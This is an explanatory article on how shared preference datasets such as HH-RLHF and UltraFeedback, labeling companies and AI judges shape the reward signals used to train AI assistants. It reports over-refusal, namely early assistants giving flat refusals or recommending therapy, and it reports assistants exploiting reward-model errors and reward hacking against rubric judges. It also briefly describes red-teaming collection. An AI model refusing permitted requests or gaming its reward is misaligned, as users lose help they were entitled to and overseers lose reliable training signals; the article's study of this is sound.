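# Shared preference datasets and data-labeling companies in the training of AI assistants

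## How preference judgments become a reward signal

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Such a model can continue a rant as readily as a legal brief. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Part of this training uses recorded judgments, in which someone compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers need many of these judgments and often do not collect them from scratch. Some download public collections, such as UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the latter released by Claude's developer, Anthropic. Many buy from labeling companies, which recruit and manage raters (people paid to compare, score or write answers) and may work for several competing developers at once.

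Assistants trained on the same preference judgments may learn to favor the same kinds of answers. Whether they do depends on how the judgments are used in training.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user's friend is giving a wedding speech tomorrow and wants the user's opinion on it. The user thinks the speech is not very good and asks the model what to tell her. The model produces two answers. Answer A suggests praising the speech's warmth and proposing one small cut, while Answer B suggests telling her plainly that it drags and offering to rewrite it together tonight. Neither answer is wrong, and a rater who cares most about tact will pick A, while one who cares most about candor will pick B.

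The record of that choice (the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer) is a preference pair, and a collection of such pairs is a preference dataset. A pair records little of the rater's thinking. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's raters could also mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers threw out the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" meant, and their own choices matched the raters' only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

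A pile of choices is not yet something to train against, because the assistant will go on to write answers that nobody has compared. Developers therefore fit a reward model: a language model altered so that it outputs a single number for any answer to any prompt. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

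P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 70% of raters choose A, the best fit sets P to 0.7, which makes the score gap ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Only the gap matters, since adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

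In HH-RLHF, each pair of answers records one person's choice. A reward model arrives at a probability like 0.85 for a question about a wedding speech by averaging over many similar prompts, where some people chose the tactful answer and others the candid one.

Bai and colleagues checked whether the score gaps predicted raters' choices at the rate the formula implies. The predictions were close for reward models trained only on helpfulness data. For models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, raters chose the higher-scored answer slightly more often than predicted. These results cover answers like those in the training data. On a test item unlike that data, the reward model scored a confident but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know".

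### From the score to the assistant

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the assistant toward answers that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the quantity to maximize as the average score minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. This divergence measures how far the assistant's probabilities over possible answers have moved. The penalty limits that movement because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Without this penalty, the assistant can also collapse into giving one high-scoring answer every time.

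The exact solution to this problem is an assistant that gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). If the starting model is equally likely to give answers A and B, and β is 1, the trained assistant gives A 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. If β is 0.1, the odds in favor of A are about 4,800 to 1, so the assistant almost never gives B, the candid answer that 30% of raters wanted.

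Real training only approximates this, and it can go wrong when the assistant exploits errors in the reward model. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained an assistant against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one. Both halves came from the same data collection, so even reward models trained on closely matched data can disagree once an assistant is heavily optimized against one of them.

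Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the exact solution to give an answer's score in terms of the ideal assistant's probabilities. The score r equals β ln(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes that term, and the difference goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer can then train the assistant directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one and taking larger steps where the assistant's implied ranking is more wrong. For the wedding speech, training aims at the same 0.85 gap as before. The method appeals to anyone with a ready-made dataset, and Rafailov and colleagues remark that in practice one would like to reuse public ones. A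 shared dataset can thus shape an assistant whose developer never built a reward model. The broader term "reward signal" covers anything used in training to indicate that an answer is good, including a reward model's score or a bare preference label.

### Judges, rubrics and environments

The rater can also be a language model, called an AI judge. A developer shows it the prompt, the two answers and written instructions on what to prefer, then records its choice. An AI judge supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback. AI judges can also replace the reward model during training, as one did for the model NVIDIA describes in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). That judge, built on Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it scores each and ranks them. Developers call this a generative reward model. The process still relies on human choices, because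 NVIDIA trained the judge by the method of HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and used HelpSteer3 again as part of the data for RLHF.

A reward can also come from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. It treats Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method of steering AI feedback with a fixed set of written principles, as the general case, in which the same criteria apply to every prompt.

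A rubric for the wedding speech might give 2 points for a change the friend can make by tomorrow, 3 for candor about the speech's weakness and 2 for leaving her confidence intact. Answer A, which most raters preferred, earns 4 points and loses to answer B, which earns 5. If the last two weights were swapped, answer A would win. People still disagree about whether tact or candor matters more, but whoever sets the weights decides the matter before any answer is written.

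Experts sometimes write the rubrics. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports substantial gains in instruction following and multi-step tasks from modest amounts of training on expert-written rubrics. An AI judge usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the choice of judge matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the labeling company Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics, then had a panel of three leading models from different families re-score the results. Weak judges had given credit that the panel did not, for instance when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. Stronger judges reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

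For tasks with a checkable outcome, developers build RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or tasks in which software computes the reward. An assistant might have to change a booking by calling the right tools, and the environment then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), for example, defines the reward as the share of required criteria met, minus a deduction for forbidden content. Causing a side effect that nobody requested caps the reward at zero, and trying to reach the environment's own backend earns −0.25.

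Recent developer reports, such as those on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 series, show how much work these methods have taken over. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), training across many environments is the primary stage, and RLHF is a separate, later stage for instruction following, robustness and overall interaction quality. Two months later, for the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models and used them to teach the final model. It used RLHF mainly for the chat specialist, but also mixed RLHF data into the training of the specialist for instruction following and factuality, to keep it from overfitting to its environments.

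*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, it uses rubrics, and the model under training judges its own answers, with only a minimal set of human annotations. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a blend of fixed rules, reward models and generative reward models, alongside more than 10,000 automatically checkable coding environments. Z.ai also added answers written by human experts, because models trained only on model-written text tended to drift toward a recognizable "model-like" style.

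All these developers release their models' weights, so their reports are weak evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But the reports suggest that developers now use preference pairs mainly for conversation, and far less for tasks where software can check the result. Conversation includes requests like the wedding speech, which raise open questions of tone and tact.

Training with rubrics can still rely on older preference datasets. *MatrixReward* (2026) took 2,560 prompts for its experiments from UltraFeedback, a shared public dataset. A DeepSeek model read the dataset's four stored answers to each prompt and wrote three to five rubrics, and a Qwen model served as the judge. The experiments used UltraFeedback's prompts and answers without its preference labels, and relied on other developers' models for both the rubrics and the scores.

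### What developers can share

Sharing can mean several things, with different consequences.

When two developers train on the same dataset, their preference pairs are identical, including individual raters' mistakes. Any difference between their reward signals must come from something else, such as the base model (the language model from which each trains its reward model or assistant) or the other data each uses.

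Hiring the same labeling company links two developers much less closely than sharing a dataset does. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical arrangement, in which the developer writes the guidelines and the raters interpret them. One client's guidelines may put candor first and another's may put kindness first. The same company can serve both, and the two datasets will then favor different responses about the wedding speech. Using the same company therefore doesn't imply that developers share data or guidelines. These companies also sell more than preference pairs. For example, NVIDIA built the office-work specialist for Nemotron 3 Ultra on tasks from AfterQuery, a supplier of training data.

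The same person can also work as a rater for several companies. The more the guidelines leave to raters' judgment, the more their own tastes affect the labels, and Anthropic's early instructions left a great deal to their judgment.

Sharing an AI judge can make developers' preference judgments more alike than sharing a data-labeling company does. Two developers who give the same model the same instructions will get largely the same judgments, even on new prompts that aren't in any shared dataset. They can reduce this similarity by changing the instructions. For example, the judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra compares answers using written principles it is given.

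Sharing data, raters or judges does not guarantee similar results. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, discuss two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". Similar results can also arise without sharing, because most people prefer correct arithmetic to wrong arithmetic, whoever employs them. Homogenization therefore means that developers' reward signals become more alike than they would be if data, raters and judges were not shared. Measuring how much developers share requires different evidence from testing whether sharing makes their reward signals, and the values assistants learn from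 them, more alike.

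## Why shared data and raters could make reward signals alike

Preference labels combine the tastes of raters who want different things. Developers who train on the same labels start with the same mix of tastes, and they often can't separate those tastes using the data.

### How pooling hides disagreement

Suppose that 60% of raters put tact first and choose answer A, the gentle reply about the wedding speech, with probability 0.9. The other 40% put candor first and choose it with probability 0.4. The pooled rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. From this rate the reward model learns a score gap of 0.85, the same gap it would learn if every rater chose A 70% of the time. Fitted separately, the tactful group has a gap of 2.20 and the candid group one of −0.41. The weighted average of these is 1.16, which also differs from the pooled gap.

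Ties can produce the same 0.70 rate if 40% of raters always choose A and the other 60% see no difference and choose at random. Disagreement in forced choices may come from lasting differences between raters, from ties that the format hides, or from both, an ambiguity that *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines.

Richer data can separate some of these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a result that identifying hidden types of rater takes rankings of three or more answers, and that pairwise choices alone are not enough. But *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that pairwise comparisons are almost always enough if there are exactly two types, each following the Bradley-Terry formula, and the comparisons cover every pair among at least five answers. HH-RLHF has two answers per prompt and UltraFeedback has four.

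With 40% tactful raters instead of 60%, the pooled rate falls to 0.60 and the score gap to 0.41. The two assistants might still behave alike, because training exaggerates small gaps. With β at 0.1, odds of 1.5 to 1 among raters become about 58 to 1 in the assistant. But with only 10% tactful raters, the rate is 0.45, and the assistant leans toward B, the candid reply. Two developers with separate rater pools can therefore end up with assistants that favor opposite replies, which is less likely if they share a pool.

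### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from such a mixture. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater was. They proved that when there is hidden context, a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each answer by the average probability that it beats the other answers in the set.

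This can put the majority's favorite second. For example, a third answer, C, might tell the friend that her speech drags and offer no help. If the tactful 60% rank the answers A, B, C, the candid 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone now chooses according to their ranking, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C. A's average win rate is therefore 60% and B's is 70%, so the reward model scores B highest. Without C, it would have scored A highest.

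The ranking depends on both who the raters were and which answers they saw. Developers who hire the same raters but show them answers from their own models can end up with different rankings. With a shared dataset, the raters and the answers are the same for every developer.

A Borda count also barely reflects how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the few who need it and bothers the rest only slightly, yet it loses most comparisons and so gets a low score. Under mild conditions, the Borda ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if disagreement is random variation that is independent and equally spread for every answer. In general, though, no method can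 guarantee recovering that average from comparisons alone.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from a fixed set of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models are trained on a few answers per prompt and estimate scores for the rest from similar prompts, so the exact Borda ranking is an idealization.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested real data from HH-RLHF, in which raters labeled one part for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the whole dataset gets no information about which criterion each label reflects. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time. A model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time,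 a compromise that neither set of labeling instructions specified. Any developer who trains one reward model on the whole dataset takes on a similar compromise. *Helpful or Safe?* argues that UltraFeedback's single label also hides a choice between helpfulness and safety.

Training without a separate reward model, as DPO does, doesn't avoid the problem, since *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO also follows the Borda count. Using several reward models helps. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), ensembles of two to four matched the split of raters' votes better than any single deterministic reward model could. This approach requires data in which several people judged the same pair, which HH-RLHF lacks.

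### How much sharing could add

An invented example helps to separate sharing from other sources of similarity. Treat a developer's reward for an answer as the sum of four independent parts:

- judgments common to people in general, with variance 4
- habits of the particular dataset or rater pool, with variance 2
- the influence of the base model, with variance 3
- noise from training, with variance 1

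The correlation between two developers' rewards is the variance they have in common divided by the total.

| Arrangement | Variance in common | Total variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pools | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Same pool | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Each mixes a common and a private pool equally | 4.5 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Each mixes two private pools equally | 4 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Separate pools, same base model | 7 | 10 | 0.70 |

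The total drops to 9 because mixing two pools averages out some of their habits. This averaging would also produce nearly half of the rise from 0.40 to 0.50 without any sharing, since two private pools already give 0.44. The highest correlation in the table is between developers who share a base model but no preference data, so similarity alone does not prove that developers share preference data.

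The effect of a shared pool also depends on the question, and in these examples it is larger where people agree less. For arithmetic, where people mostly agree, the common part might be 14 instead of 4, and a shared pool would raise the correlation from 0.70 to 0.80. For the wedding speech, the common part might be 1, and a shared pool would raise the correlation from 0.14 to 0.43.

Experiments support the idea of separate parts, though not these particular sizes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on held-out helpfulness data. But when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time. They also shared mistakes,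 so averaging several of them did not stop assistants from overusing formulaic answer formats.

The noise term is harder to estimate. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and the same frozen base model. The variance of their scores for a single answer averaged above 4 on every test set. Some of this variance may be harmless, since only the differences between one model's scores matter.

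Shared mistakes are also hard to find by comparing reward models with one another. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error common to all evaluators shifts their average without causing disagreement. Detecting such an error requires a standard independent of those evaluators.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study a similar problem in hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms hire in random order, each choosing its top-ranked remaining candidate. Each firm can use its own private ranking or a more accurate one available to both. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm hires that ranking's second choice, without an independent assessment of the candidates.

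Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can rationally choose the shared ranking and still hire worse people overall than if both had used their own. The proof requires that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. It also requires that the firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The loss can be small, about 4% in one example with three candidates. The shared ranking causes no loss under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to longer rankings.

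Developers of AI assistants have the same incentive as the firms in the hiring analogy. A public dataset can be better than anything a small developer could collect, so each developer has good reason to use it even if the field as a whole loses variety. The harm in the hiring case does not carry over, because it depends on only one firm being able to hire a given candidate, while any number of assistants can give the same answer.

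Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that models like this one assume errors are independent when nobody shares an algorithm, although people and algorithms make correlated errors anyway. In their hiring simulation, a single algorithm that averaged many independent estimates did better than separate algorithms, which in turn did better than an ordinary shared one. By the same logic, a shared dataset drawn from many rater pools could make developers' rewards both more accurate and more alike, so homogenization would not necessarily be harmful.

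### The component-sharing hypothesis

Developers rarely share a whole system, but they do share parts. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same training data or models will tend to fail the same people. They measured this by dividing the fraction of people failed by every system by the fraction expected by chance. If two systems each fail 10% of people, the overlap expected by chance is 1%, so an observed overlap of 3% gives a score of 3.

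Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of sharing training data by training simple classifiers on credit and census records. In one setup, all the classifiers learned from the same people's records. In the other, each learned from different people drawn from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical in the two setups, but classifiers trained on the same records generally erred on the same people more often. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the datasets grew.

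Using the same records resembles downloading the same preference dataset, and drawing fresh records from one source resembles buying separate labels from one rater pool under the same guidelines. If the same fading occurs with preference data, two large purchases from one pool could make developers' reward signals almost as similar as a shared dataset would. But the test used small tables of records and tasks with known answers, which are very different from judging tact.

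Sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results. With images, classifiers trained from scratch failed the same people more often than classifiers built on a shared model did. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the shared model's broad pretraining kept the classifiers from learning quirks of the small dataset.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 language models already in use on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Other things equal, this rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. This fits the hypothesis, but more accurate models also made more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures.

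These figures depend on how independence is defined. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the same kind of data and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But this correction can hide real similarity. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement, because the method attributed errors that all the models made to the difficulty of the questions.

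Preference training may itself make answers more uniform. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of a single model on questions about common misconceptions. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 before DPO to 0.80 after it. Because these were copies of one model, the result is not evidence that developers who share data produce similar models.

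### When sharing would change little

Different guidelines can offset much of the effect of sharing raters, because they can lead the same rater to label the same pair in opposite ways. Developers who download the same finished labels don't get this variation unless they relabel the data.

Differences between base models can also outweigh the effect of shared data, and Christian and colleagues found that these differences persist when the preference data are identical. If the base-model part in the example had a variance of 13 instead of 3, a shared pool would raise the correlation from 0.20 to 0.30, half the original increase.

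Sharing also matters little when the shared data have little influence on the reward. If the common pool gets a tenth of the weight in each developer's mix and a private pool gets the rest, sharing adds about 0.002 to the correlation. A dataset's influence can differ from its share of the training rows. A small public dataset could still determine how an assistant answers the wedding-speech question if nothing else in the mix deals with tact.

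## How HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback were made

A developer who downloads a preference dataset adopts the judgments of whoever labeled it. HH-RLHF records the choices of a small group of workers in the United States, who talked with Anthropic's models and picked the answers they preferred. The scores in UltraFeedback came from a single AI judge, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

### The people behind HH-RLHF

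Bai and colleagues found their first workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They settled on US workers with the site's "Masters" qualification because spot checks of a wider, international pool found weaker work. About 20 people were producing roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers read their conversations and kept working with the people who wrote the most varied and sophisticated ones. They selected workers for their writing rather than for making the "right" choices between answers, because writing was easier to check and they guessed that people who write well and raise interesting subjects also judge answers well.

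Anthropic also hired freelancers through Upwork, where it could pay by the hour. Eventually about 30 "select" workers, half from MTurk and half from Upwork, regularly got the high-priority tasks. MTurk pays by the task, which rewards speed, and its workers supplied 80–85% of the select group's comparisons in a typical week. A larger group from MTurk worked less regularly, mostly on attempts to provoke harmful answers. If the first 20 people had kept producing 80% of the comparisons, each would have made about 6,500 of the roughly 162,000 on average, so thousands of labels could reflect one person's taste.

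Twenty-eight select workers and 115 others answered an anonymous survey. Of the select workers, 15 were men and 13 were women, 19 were white, three were Asian and one was Black. Twenty had a college or graduate degree, and none was over 54. The larger group was older and 82% white. The published results don't cover politics or religion, which might matter more than age for some questions people ask an assistant.

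### Loose instructions, with some firm rules

Bai and colleagues left so much to the workers' judgment because they wanted to test a training technique rather than define what makes a good assistant. They hoped a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one.

The researchers did tell the workers that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. In a longer page of instructions for the helpfulness task, the researchers asked workers to look for the kind of help a friend or an expert would give. They also told workers to be suspicious of websites and statistics, to expect politeness, and to favor a polite refusal when a request was highly inappropriate.

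In one worked example in the instructions, about the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, an answer that quotes $317 is terrible because the model couldn't look up fares. It is great if the model admits this and then estimates a few hundred dollars, and good but less helpful if the model only says it can't search the internet. The example clearly reflects Anthropic's own idea of a good assistant, modest about what it knows but still willing to try.

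The same page gives little help with the wedding speech. It says a difficult personal situation may call for empathy and a practical question may call for a concise reply, but a request for advice about a friend's bad speech is a bit of both. A worker would have had to decide between tact and candor without help.

Workers didn't always follow the rules they were given. They often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, even though dead links are among the easiest falsehoods to catch. The researchers had not expected workers to do much fact-checking, regardless of the instructions. The researchers also talked with the select workers every day on Slack, where they discussed hard cases with the whole group and once sent suggestions for what to try. That probably made the workers' choices more alike than those of 30 strangers would have been.

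Large labeling projects usually check raters against "golden" answers that researchers have agreed on, or against one another. Neither check suited open-ended conversations, in which every worker faced different choices. Bai and colleagues tried having workers review each other's conversations, but people who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement because their choices were harder. The 63% agreement between researchers and workers comes from a later check of about 320 comparisons. The largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' choices did. The model was trained first on comparisons built from sites such as StackExchange and Reddit, and then on the workers' choices. The earlier training may have helped, and averaging over many workers may have removed some individual quirks.

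### Two tasks that pull in opposite directions

In the helpfulness task, a worker asked the model for help with any text-based task, saw two answers and picked the better one. The conversation then continued from that answer, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Because the workers chose the subjects, the dataset reflects their interests as well as their judgments. For instance, it contains very little code, since nobody asked them to test coding and most of them probably had little expertise in it.

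The second task was red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Workers tried to get the model to use toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and at each step they picked the *more harmful* answer. Training treats the other answer as the better one. Conversations in the red-teaming data therefore tend to get worse as they go on, while those in the helpfulness data tend to improve.

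Bai and colleagues came to regard asking red-teamers to pick the more harmful answer as a design mistake. After the first exchange, the red-teaming data rarely contain a good reply to a bad request, so a model trained on them learns what to avoid but little about what to do instead. A flat refusal is enough to score well, and some early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers would have preferred an assistant more like a hostage negotiator, which explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it. In early versions they had asked red-teamers to pick the less harmful answer, but people made errors because they found it confusing to provoke bad behavior and reward good behavior at once. The paper still advises others to collect the better answers. Anyone who trains on the released red-teaming data will face the same shortage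 of good replies.

The two kinds of label also conflict directly. The researchers trained reward models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, going from all helpfulness to all red-teaming data in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind scored significantly below 50% on the other, which is worse than guessing and means it systematically picked the wrong answer. In the bank robbery example, a detailed plan is the more helpful answer, but the red-teaming label marks it as the worse one. A model trained only on red-teaming data may likewise learn to score refusals highly, even though a refusal is useless to someone asking for a recipe.

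Training on both kinds of data mostly solved this, especially for larger models, which may learn to recognize the type of request first and score the answer accordingly. When the researchers gave the red-teaming data ten times the weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model and 1.5% for their largest. So two developers who both use all of HH-RLHF can get models that balance helpfulness and harmlessness differently, depending on how they mix the parts and how large the models are.

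### Three rounds of data

Bai and colleagues collected the comparisons in three tranches, each with better models writing the answers.

| Tranche | Where the answers came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to imitate a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
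| Online | Assistants trained with RLHF and updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The reward model used in the second tranche had learned from the first, so workers' earlier choices helped decide which answers they saw later. In the third, online tranche, they compared answers from assistants trained using earlier labels. Their choices also became harder to predict, with the final reward model matching them 74% of the time on the first tranche, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. Upwork workers in the online tranche could also edit an answer, which created a comparison between the edited version and the original, but these pairs made up less than a tenth of that tranche.

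HH-RLHF's base tranche has almost equal numbers of helpfulness and red-teaming labels, but red-teaming labels make up about 27% of all three tranches combined.

Bai and colleagues released the helpfulness data first and promised to release the rest later. They argued that developers should share this kind of data openly and keep it separate from commercial data. They also suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a high-quality preference dataset and give a wider set of people a say in it. Such a dataset might even begin to set standards for how AI should behave. They did not intend HH-RLHF to be that dataset. They said that workers' common sense was enough for testing a technique, and that they had avoided the question of how deployed assistants ought to behave. Developers who train products on HH-RLHF are therefore relying on those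 workers' common sense to answer that question.

### One judge for 64,000 prompts

In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid the cost of human raters. The team, based largely at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, and 10,000 each came from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, which were made largely with language models. The rest were trick questions and standard language tasks. The team did not deliberately add safety conversations, so UltraFeedback has no counterpart to Anthropic's red-teaming data.

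For each prompt, UltraFeedback picked four models at random from a pool of 17 to write answers. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models and included several sizes of the same model, so that a model family's writing style would not be a proxy for quality. Each model also got a principle to follow, such as using words like "perhaps" when unsure.

GPT-4 then read the four answers side by side and rated each from 1 to 5 on four qualities, giving a reason every time:

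- **Instruction-following** is how well the answer fits the user's goal and any restrictions.
- **Truthfulness** means sticking to the facts and to the prompt, without contradictions.
- **Honesty** means knowing what one doesn't know and expressing that uncertainty.
- **Helpfulness** means giving useful and correct information.

GPT-4 rated answers using written standards that defined each score. For instruction-following, a 1 is an irrelevant answer. A 3 meets either the goal or the restrictions but neglects the other, or deviates slightly on both. A 5 meets every requirement. In a separate step, GPT-4 reviewed each answer individually, wrote a critique as a teacher might, and gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

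GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models, so it sometimes graded its own answers. OpenAI's models scored highest on all four qualities. Their answers may well have been the best, but these scores can't rule out that GPT-4 favored answers like its own.

Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with three students on 400 pairs of answers, 100 of them from UltraFeedback. The judges could choose a win, a tie or a loss, so random guessing would produce 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other (55–58%). It did worse on reasoning tasks such as math and coding, where the students' judgments matched an expert's check of the correct answers much more closely than GPT-4's did.

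### From four scores to one label

One of UltraFeedback's prompts is a question about the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model, suggested the morning or afternoon. GPT-4 wrote two short paragraphs that recommended a meal with healthy fats. Meta's Llama 2 opened with a greeting, gave four numbered tips and twice advised seeing a health professional. UltraLM-13B, the Tsinghua team's own model, recommended the morning or early afternoon because the body makes more vitamin D in sunlight then, which has little bearing on when to take a pill.

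The paper gives only the instruction-following scores for this prompt. The other numbers below are made up to show how a label comes about.

| Model | Instruction-following (actual) | Truthfulness (invented) | Honesty (invented) | Helpfulness (invented) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
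| UltraLM-13B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

In the actual column, GPT-4 marked its own answer down for lacking detail and gave the two longer ones full marks.

DPO needs pairs, so these scores have to be turned into a chosen and a rejected answer. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *ZEPHYR*, did this for a chat model from the AI company Hugging Face. They describe choosing the answer with the highest mean score and picking the rejected one at random from the other three, to add variety and make the task harder. Here Llama 2's answer is chosen, and each of the others has a one-in-three chance of being rejected. The label would be the same whether the rejected answer was GPT-4's, which scored a quarter of a point lower, or Falcon's, which scored 1.25 points lower. The pair also leaves out the four separate scores, so if GPT-4's answer is rejected, nothing shows that it was the more truthful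 one. *Helpful or Safe?* reports that DPO-style training widely uses a binary version of this kind.

When staff at Argilla, which makes data-labeling tools, sorted these pairs by score, they found that some of the top-rated answers were bad. GPT-4's written critiques of these answers were scathing, but the recorded overall score was usually 10, the maximum. According to dvilasuero, who documented the error in the notes to Argilla's model Notus, the staff first found hundreds of such cases and then identified about 2,000. A mistaken 10 like this could have made UltraLM's answer about vitamin D the chosen response.

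The faulty scores also affected Zephyr's training pairs, which suggests that the pairs relied on the overall score from GPT-4's critiques. The description by Tunstall and colleagues implies that they relied on an average of the four ratings instead.

Argilla built a new version from the average of the four ratings, and the chosen answer changed for about half of the prompts. The scoring error can explain only a small part of this, since the 2,000 faulty scores would affect at most about 3% of the dataset. Most of the change must come from switching between two kinds of GPT-4 score for the same answers, perhaps along with different ways of breaking ties. Two developers who both say they trained on UltraFeedback may therefore have used substantially different preference labels. Argilla treated the average as a stopgap while it worked on repairing the original scores, and left open which kind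 of score would work better once they were fixed.

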